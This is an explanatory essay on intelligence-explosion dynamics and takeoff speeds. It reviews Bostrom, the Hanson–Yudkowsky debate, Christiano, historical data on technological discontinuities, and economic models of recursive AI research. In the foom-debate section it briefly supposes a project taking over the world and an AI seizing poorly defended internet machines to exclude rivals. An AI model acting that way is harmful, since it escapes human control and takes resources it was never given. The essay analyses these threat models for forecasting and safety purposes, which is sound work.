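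Good assumed a more capable machine than his argument needs. A machine that matched a very fast John von Neumann at computer science could start an explosion, if one is possible, even if it were very bad at charming people. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, is not enough. Applied to itself, it will run faster but make the same rewrites as before, so a second application gains nothing. Yudkowsky guesses that the minimum for an explosion lies somewhere between the two.

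As the compiler example shows, a system can improve without getting better at improving. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI agents, distinguishes the agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and selects changes to it. A fixed improver can produce a series of better agents without getting better itself. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence for the proportionality thesis. Researchers would have to test whether each generation is better than the last at producing improvements.

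### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom treats the same problem as a fraction. In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his 2014 book, he writes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, most of the effort comes from human programmers. Later there may be a crossover, after which most of it comes from the system itself and any increase in the system's capability increases the effort proportionally.

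Crossover is a demanding condition. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's employees spend about 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, the faster engine saves them 0.05 per cent of their working time, so the company's next improvements arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback loop would be strong only if Google's products helped with nearly everything its employees do.

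The fraction itself is true by definition, and Benthall complains that Bostrom provides no units for any of its terms. It predicts nothing until someone specifies how recalcitrance changes. To see how much depends on this, set human-level intelligence at 1 and suppose that the system is past crossover, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is I^r, then

dI/dt = I / I^r = I^(1−r)

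This is Sandberg's growth equation, with φ = 1 − r. The table gives the time the system needs to reach various multiples of human intelligence if it is improving at a rate of 100 per cent a year when it reaches human level.

| Recalcitrance | r | Growth | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves whenever intelligence doubles | −1 | Hyperbolic | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
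| Stays constant | 0 | Exponential | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Doubles whenever intelligence quadruples | 0.5 | Quadratic | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| Doubles whenever intelligence doubles | 1 | Linear | 9 | 99 | 999 |

Benthall works through the constant and linear cases and concludes that the linear case would bring no explosion and much less danger. He also writes, mistakenly, that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise again in simulated brains once people have made the easy improvements, and he thinks takeoff could still be fast despite a moderate rise if optimization power grew quickly enough.

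The years in the table also depend on how fast the system is improving at the start, which the fraction does not specify. If the human-level system were improving at 100 per cent a day, every figure would be in days instead of years, and even linear growth would reach 1,000 times human intelligence in less than three years. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios. But exponential growth can also be very slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, compares it to a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest and never produces a "wealth explosion". At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes almost 700 years.

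### Why machines might be easy to improve

Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and that each new copy of a machine can start with all the knowledge of its predecessors, whereas every human begins as a baby. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly objects that such a mind would soon have to wait for slower processes, so progress would speed up by much less than a millionfold.

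In the book, Bostrom adds that when human-level software arrives, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed, which he calls a "hardware overhang". How easily a project can expand depends on how much hardware it already uses. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more hardware for a program that runs on one personal computer, but scaling up one that needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive.

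Existing human knowledge could provide another overhang. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but takes in text at the speed of a computer. At first it roughly matches an adult, because it thinks faster but knows less. A few weeks later it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why such a machine would not have read most of the internet already, while it was learning to read. Developers would likewise have bought plenty of hardware earlier if it was cheap and helpful. Overhangs are also one-off gains, so they could not keep a feedback loop going. The commenter was right about knowledge, because developers now train language models on an enormous amount of text from the start. Some hardware overhang remains, because developers can use the chips that trained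 a model to run many copies of it, as the company in AI 2027 does with its superhuman coder.

Bostrom's most dramatic reason is that programmers might take a long time to find "one key insight" while they got everything else working. When they found it, the system could jump from below human level to radically above it without passing through the levels in between. *Superintelligence 6* replies that this is conceivable but seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any research project.

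In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor makes a more basic objection, that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is its neglect of what intelligence is. This matters most for Bostrom's idea that one key insight could cause a sudden jump in capability. A single discovery might complete an AI if intelligence consists of one central procedure. But if intelligence is a collection of many skills, each with its own difficulties, there may be no last piece to find, and a gain in one skill would leave the others unchanged. Bostrom needs something like the first account to be true, and he does not establish it.

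He also gives reasons why people might fail to notice that recalcitrance was low. An AI might contain a specialised problem-solver and a weaker general one. The system's results would stay the same while the general one improved, then suddenly begin to climb once it overtook the specialised one. Bostrom also quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost the same point on the scale of possible minds, so an AI that took decades to reach the first might pass the second within about a month. These are good reasons to distrust apparent calm, but, as another comment on *Superintelligence 6* observes, they do not show that the next improvement will be easy to find.

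### Definition and evidence

Some of these premises are true by definition. A machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity surpasses them at designing machines, and Bostrom defines recalcitrance so that the rate of growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Enough equal proportional gains will also add up to superintelligence as a matter of logic.

The other premises are empirical. Developers may or may not reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, and governments may or may not stop them. The proportionality thesis is also empirical, although Good's word "unquestionably" made it sound like a point of logic. It would be false if each improvement made the next one so much harder to find that a cleverer designer could not keep up, and estimates of diminishing returns in research bear directly on that. Hanson's main doubt is about crossover,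 which is empirical too. He sees little reason to think a single AI project could contribute more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does.

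## The case for a gradual and widely shared takeoff

Hanson's doubt that one project could outpace the rest of the world comes from a general view of how innovation works. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement.)

### Many small innovations

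Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them repeatedly while keeping the results to itself. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will enter them and in effect take over the world. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. If nothing could, he saw no reason to believe the same story about a small team with a self-improving AI.

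The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could provide tools for making better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

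If most improvements happen elsewhere, a project that shuts itself off will fall behind. It would do better to buy what others make well and sell what it makes well, which also benefits its suppliers and customers. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks if firms need one another's products, share standards and can copy what leaks out. He thought the gains from farming and industry had been much less lopsided than those from the origin of life, when one form apparently eliminated all others. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

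Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of work. A better mouse didn't improve Engelbart's brain, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that does the thinking. He also pointed out that rivals can share a design but not a computer, so an AI that seized poorly defended machines on the internet could keep other AIs out of them. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that assist researchers but weaker evidence about machines that replace them.

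### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also appealed to economic history. He counted only three bursts of mutual improvement that substantially changed the world's growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his rough figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and industry by nearly 70. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky summarized this forecast as a doubling time of one month.

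At that rate, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson's takeoff is gradual only in the sense that no single project gets far ahead of everyone else. A widely shared takeoff also would not necessarily benefit everyone. Hanson noted that farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming.

Hanson's forecast relies on only two past jumps and does not depend on which innovation comes next. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to leave that out. He could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, would shorten the doubling time to about seven years. But he saw no reason why the doubling time should stop at one month with an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and rewrote its own code.

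Hanson replied that his own approach used well-tested ideas from economics, while Yudkowsky's theory was new. Yudkowsky held that history speeds up most when an innovation changes the process that produces further innovations, as sex did for evolution, and writing and science did for human culture. Hanson objected that farming more plausibly led to writing than the other way round, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the speed at which designs improve, which may not show up in output. For example, if a new kind of wolf hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy, the same prey may support fewer wolves. That is a fair point, but it makes his theory harder to check against history.

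### A slightly worse system comes first

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as having taken over the gradualist side.

Christiano's simpler argument, from a 2018 essay, is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-transforming AI would have almost as large an effect. He concludes that the world will already have changed a great deal by the time superintelligence arrives.

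This depends on many people looking for the opportunity. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, to earn six months of enormous profits. Intermediate versions are usually possible because most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work passably without some of them. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of guns, which began as worse weapons than crossbows and improved piece by piece.

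Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what happens when AI overtakes human researchers. Christiano thought AI should overtake them when the two are about equally fast, at which point AI might take about a year to become twice as useful. He saw no reason why an AI that could double its abilities in ten seconds should still be behind human researchers.

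Christiano thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

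### Chimpanzees, chain reactions and the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. His favourite example was the chimpanzee. Its brain is about a third the size of ours and shares most of its design, but chimpanzees cannot get even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. An ability can improve abruptly if nothing was selecting for it before. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies want their systems to be useful from the start, so they would not overlook such an easy improvement for long.

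Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still produced a small change that made a mind much better at a vast range of tasks, so such changes are possible. He granted that AI might first become general while still weaker than a human, but said developers could then give it a hundred times more compute. He saw no reason to expect years of economic growth before it became dangerous. Christiano's answer shows that the leap from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to what AI developers will experience, but it does not rule out a similar leap. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of that answer, concludes in favour of only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

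Nuclear criticality is a harder case for Christiano. An hour before the first pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced almost no power. A chain reaction dies out at a k of 0.999 and grows at 1.001, and Yudkowsky thought a small gain in ability could likewise separate an AI whose improvements soon stop from one that keeps improving. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to the historical pattern. He said arguments for a jump in AI would persuade him if they were nearly as strong as those for a jump in explosives.

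Christiano, however, counted the contributions of humans and AI to AI research together. Human researchers already make steady progress, and an AI that cannot sustain improvement by itself can still speed them up. If it makes the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. A nuclear pile just below criticality has no such outside progress to add to. *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the comparison more completely, denying that AI development has a critical point beyond which humans cannot remain in control. It argues that an AI system's effects depend heavily on the setting in which people use it, so they are still undecided when it is released.

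Yudkowsky's third example was the Wright brothers. He said the prototypes they built before their first powered aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Christiano did not answer this example directly in 2021, but what he said about AlphaGo applies to it. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano explained that a large laboratory had entered a field in which a single programmer could previously build the best system. He thought the jump was still worth only a few years of progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly attributes most of the breakthrough in flight to the small amount of research on it, but concedes that there are few steps between not flying and flying.

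Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending on a field does not guarantee heavy spending on the right idea. In 1903 the world spent heavily on transport but little on machines like the Wrights'. Companies might similarly spend a trillion dollars on AI while a small team elsewhere found the method that mattered. Christiano therefore has to assume that investors will recognise the path to powerful AI early and invest heavily in it. Yudkowsky considered that possible but unusual in the history of technology.

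### How often technology jumps

Both men could choose examples that suited them, so a more systematic count is useful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collected suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then looked for suitable measures with historical data. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas.

They measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least a hundred "large", and judged by eye whether each was a clear break from the earlier trend, which they called "robust". They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust,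 and these came from ten events:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
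| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

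Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed abrupt. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, which found 12 apparently big jumps. The author guessed that about four of the 50, or 8 per cent, would pass the stricter test, and suspected that even this was too high.

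The kinds of measures that jumped support Christiano's view. In Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, the 16 measures of a product's features, such as its size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 measures had 0.7. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. If developers work hardest to improve overall usefulness, as Christiano expects, these cases suggest that usefulness will improve more smoothly than any single feature.

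But Grace also shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. At its top speed of about 30 miles an hour, the Wright Flyer would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903. Aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, and by then they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped suddenly, but anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen it coming. An AI could similarly improve for years at something that matters little until it passes a threshold, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

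Fifteen of the trends changed their growth rate sharply, and in fourteen of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress ahead. The study included two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument strong enough to conclude that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are rare, but it leaves the question open.

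### What has happened since 2021

Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming greatly before anything more dramatic happened. They have developed roughly that way since OpenAI released its Codex assistant in 2021. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky can reply that he never predicted jumps on existing tests. He said in 2021 that the decisive technology's strength might first appear on tasks that few people were measuring.

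Income from AI coding tools grew faster than Christiano guessed. He suggested that Codex might start by earning less than $10 million a year and that this income might then double annually, which would give less than $160 million after four years. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Yudkowsky also made the better forecast about mathematics. In early 2022, Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence for his wider view.

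Investment has gone more as Christiano expected. He predicted soaring valuations and eventually trillions of dollars for AI, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own view. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. If powerful AI comes from the kind of model they are all building, the Wright brothers will be a poor comparison, because this is one of the most crowded fields in the world.

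Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and each of these models has a wide range of skills. Both facts fit Hanson's picture of widely spread innovation badly. Yudkowsky already counted the language model GPT-3 against Hanson in 2021, because one general method had produced many skills at once. But rivals usually match a new model within months, and models that anyone can download follow some months behind. Information still leaks between companies, and none has pulled far ahead of all the others. Competition does not always close such gaps quickly, though. Christiano predicted that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, would be unable to keep its high profit margins, but it kept them and in 2025 was the most valuable company in the world.

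Christiano's test is whether AI first speeds up research moderately. This is easier to check than his forecasts about the whole economy, and companies have begun to measure such speedups in their own work.

### Smooth and steep

Even if Christiano is right that slightly weaker systems come first, they may not come much earlier. Suppose an AI must be eight times as capable as the first economically important system to transform the world, which takes three doublings. The gap between the two systems is three years if capability doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every month. Progress is smooth in both cases. To argue for a gap of years, Christiano must also claim that AI will still be improving at roughly today's pace when it overtakes human researchers.

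*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest. Each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still very steep.

Steady growth can also look sudden if people notice only some levels of capability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

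## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

How fast AI improves depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but each advance may make the next one harder to find. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that combines both effects, and several recent models of the intelligence explosion start from it.

### The Jones model

Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour, the equation is:

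dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The equation leaves out a constant that only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, L^λ / A^β. With β = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples.

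Now suppose AI takes over the research and runs on a fixed supply of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. This is Sandberg's growth equation again, with φ = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

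The table gives three cases with β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% longer | 84 months | 251 months | Never |
| 0.6 | 7% shorter | 45 months | 67 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 29% shorter | 19.8 months | 20.5 months | 20.5 months |

With λ = 0.4, progress keeps slowing but never stops, and efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in seven years. With λ = 0.6, efficiency doubles infinitely many times within seven and a half years.

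No real process could complete such a series. With λ = 1, the tenth doubling takes eight days, the twentieth six hours and the thirtieth eleven minutes, but developers need weeks or months to train a large model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one pass around the feedback loop the "generation time", and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. Suppose instead that every generation takes six months, and that capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third, and so on. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

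Developers could shorten the generation time by using part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. For example, they could use a thirtyfold gain to cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. That would delay an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

Algorithmic efficiency must also have a ceiling, since no algorithm will make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. If that ceiling is many factors of ten above today's level, progress might follow a hyperbolic curve for only a year or two and still produce an enormous gain in capability.

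### Estimating the return to research

λ and β are difficult to measure separately for AI research, but their ratio is enough to determine whether progress would accelerate. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The three cases in the table have returns of 0.8, 1.2 and 2, and progress accelerates only if the return is above 1.

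In most fields, ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that steady progress took ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This is strong evidence that β is above zero, and it means a fixed number of human researchers could not keep up exponential growth. But it does not rule out an explosion, because AI labour might grow faster than the difficulty. Even in computer hardware, Davidson estimated a historical return of about 7, though that may be somewhat too high.

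The evidence on software is closer to the threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates that Epoch AI made for several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
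| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. For chess, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 1.12. Both ranges include 1, so neither result shows whether the return is above it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models of 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Language models are the most relevant of these fields, so this estimate favours acceleration a little.

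All these figures come from years when researchers had more and more chips. Eth and Davidson first estimated a return of 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of computing, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales to explore.

Even a return below 1 could bring a year of fast progress. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the return is 0.7 and AI has already sped up research so much that software efficiency doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer, but the five together make AI software about thirty times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of today's progress, including growth in hardware, but in this example it would come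 after AI had become able to do all AI research.

### From a return to a forecast

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this model into a forecast. The forecast begins when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays fixed and only software improves. The result depends mainly on how much this AI initially speeds up software research, the return to research, and how far software is from its ceiling.

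Their median return is 1.2, which they reach by starting from the estimate for image recognition and adjusting it five times.

| Step | Return |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the value of making AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for a fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 |
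| Allow for ideas that get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are larger than the gap between the final figure and 1, and several are guesses. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. They use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 to allow for this uncertainty.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the ceiling by comparison with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, they estimate, while training the first AI that can automate AI research might take 10^28, or ten thousand times as many. AI could also learn more efficiently than people do, because human learning is far from perfect. For example, people spend only a few hours a day on relevant study, and much of their teaching is poor. Davidson and Houlden conclude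 that the ceiling is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above this first AI, which would be 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. They call this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty.

Their simulations give a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of total AI progress, measured at the recent rate, will happen in one year or less. The probability of more than ten years of progress in that time is about 20 per cent. The simulations assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so three years of total progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. Thirty years of total progress in one year would require either an efficiency improvement of about 30 orders of magnitude or an entirely new approach to AI.

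The forecast of three years of progress in one depends more on the initial speed-up than on later acceleration. In the median case, software research immediately becomes eight times as fast. At that constant speed, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress. The feedback loop adds little because, with the median values, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling, so a return that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings.

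The evidence for the speed-up includes a survey of only five AI researchers, who thought such AI would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. To forecast ten years of progress in one year, the model usually also needs the return to stay high for a long time and the ceiling to be far away. In a version where AI gradually speeds up research before it can automate everything, the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, presumably because that version also starts with a higher return and a more distant ceiling.

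### A threshold of 15 per cent

The simulations describe what happens after AI has taken over research completely. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. By their condition, acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- **The return to research**, which they set at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling every year.
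- **The response of capability to efficiency**, which they set at about 6.5. Epoch's data suggest that one per cent more effective compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 0.065 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which turns this into an elasticity of 6.5.
- **The response of research effort to capability**, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

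The first two figures determine how large the third must be. One more ECI point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15. With a return of 1, 15 per cent more efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent to supply the extra effort the next point requires. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

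For comparison, they roughly estimated how much each point has added to engineers' productivity since Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about tenfold or more.

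The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from people's own estimates, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. More importantly, it measures the productivity of labour, which is only one input to research. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of developing AI models. Then making labour four times as productive multiplies research effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. That is a gain of 3 per cent a point, and the loop would have to be five times as strong to sustain acceleration.

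In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam cites the same model and similarly concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

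Other weaknesses in the calibration could mean the threshold is easier to reach. The 9 per cent average understates the effect of the latest models if most of the gain came recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each was worth about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

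The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Published estimates range from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for all software improvements combined. If research effort triples every year, the lower figure puts the threshold above 40 per cent a point, while the higher figure puts it at about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would imply a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

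Their conclusion that the loop is not yet strong enough is therefore only a best guess. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they split research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how fast their algorithms improve. The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and this wider loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone could not.

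### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

The Jones model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

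An intelligence explosion requires both the capability and the efficiency of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. With Tadepalli's baseline figures, if AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour makes research only about six times as productive. If only capability improves, each new model can do more tasks than its predecessor, but the company has no more AI labour to spread across them.

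Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold, and 3.45 for capability. The capability estimate is based partly on how quickly AI has become able to complete longer tasks. Tadepalli also drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. The return for efficiency was high enough in 56 per cent of the draws and for capability in 85 per cent, but both were high enough in only 49 per cent.

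As Tadepalli points out, the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out experiment compute and never reaches full automation, because some share of the tasks always remains for humans. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws is more robust. Estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from about 1.1 times to 3.2 times, and learning the true figure would remove more of the uncertainty than learning all the other inputs.

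*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a different criticism, that models in which AI labour grows only because algorithms become more efficient describe an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than improving efficiency, so these models may give something like a lower bound. But greater intelligence would make a large difference only if better judgement achieved things that more copies could not, and economists have little data on this.

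### Spurts and ceilings

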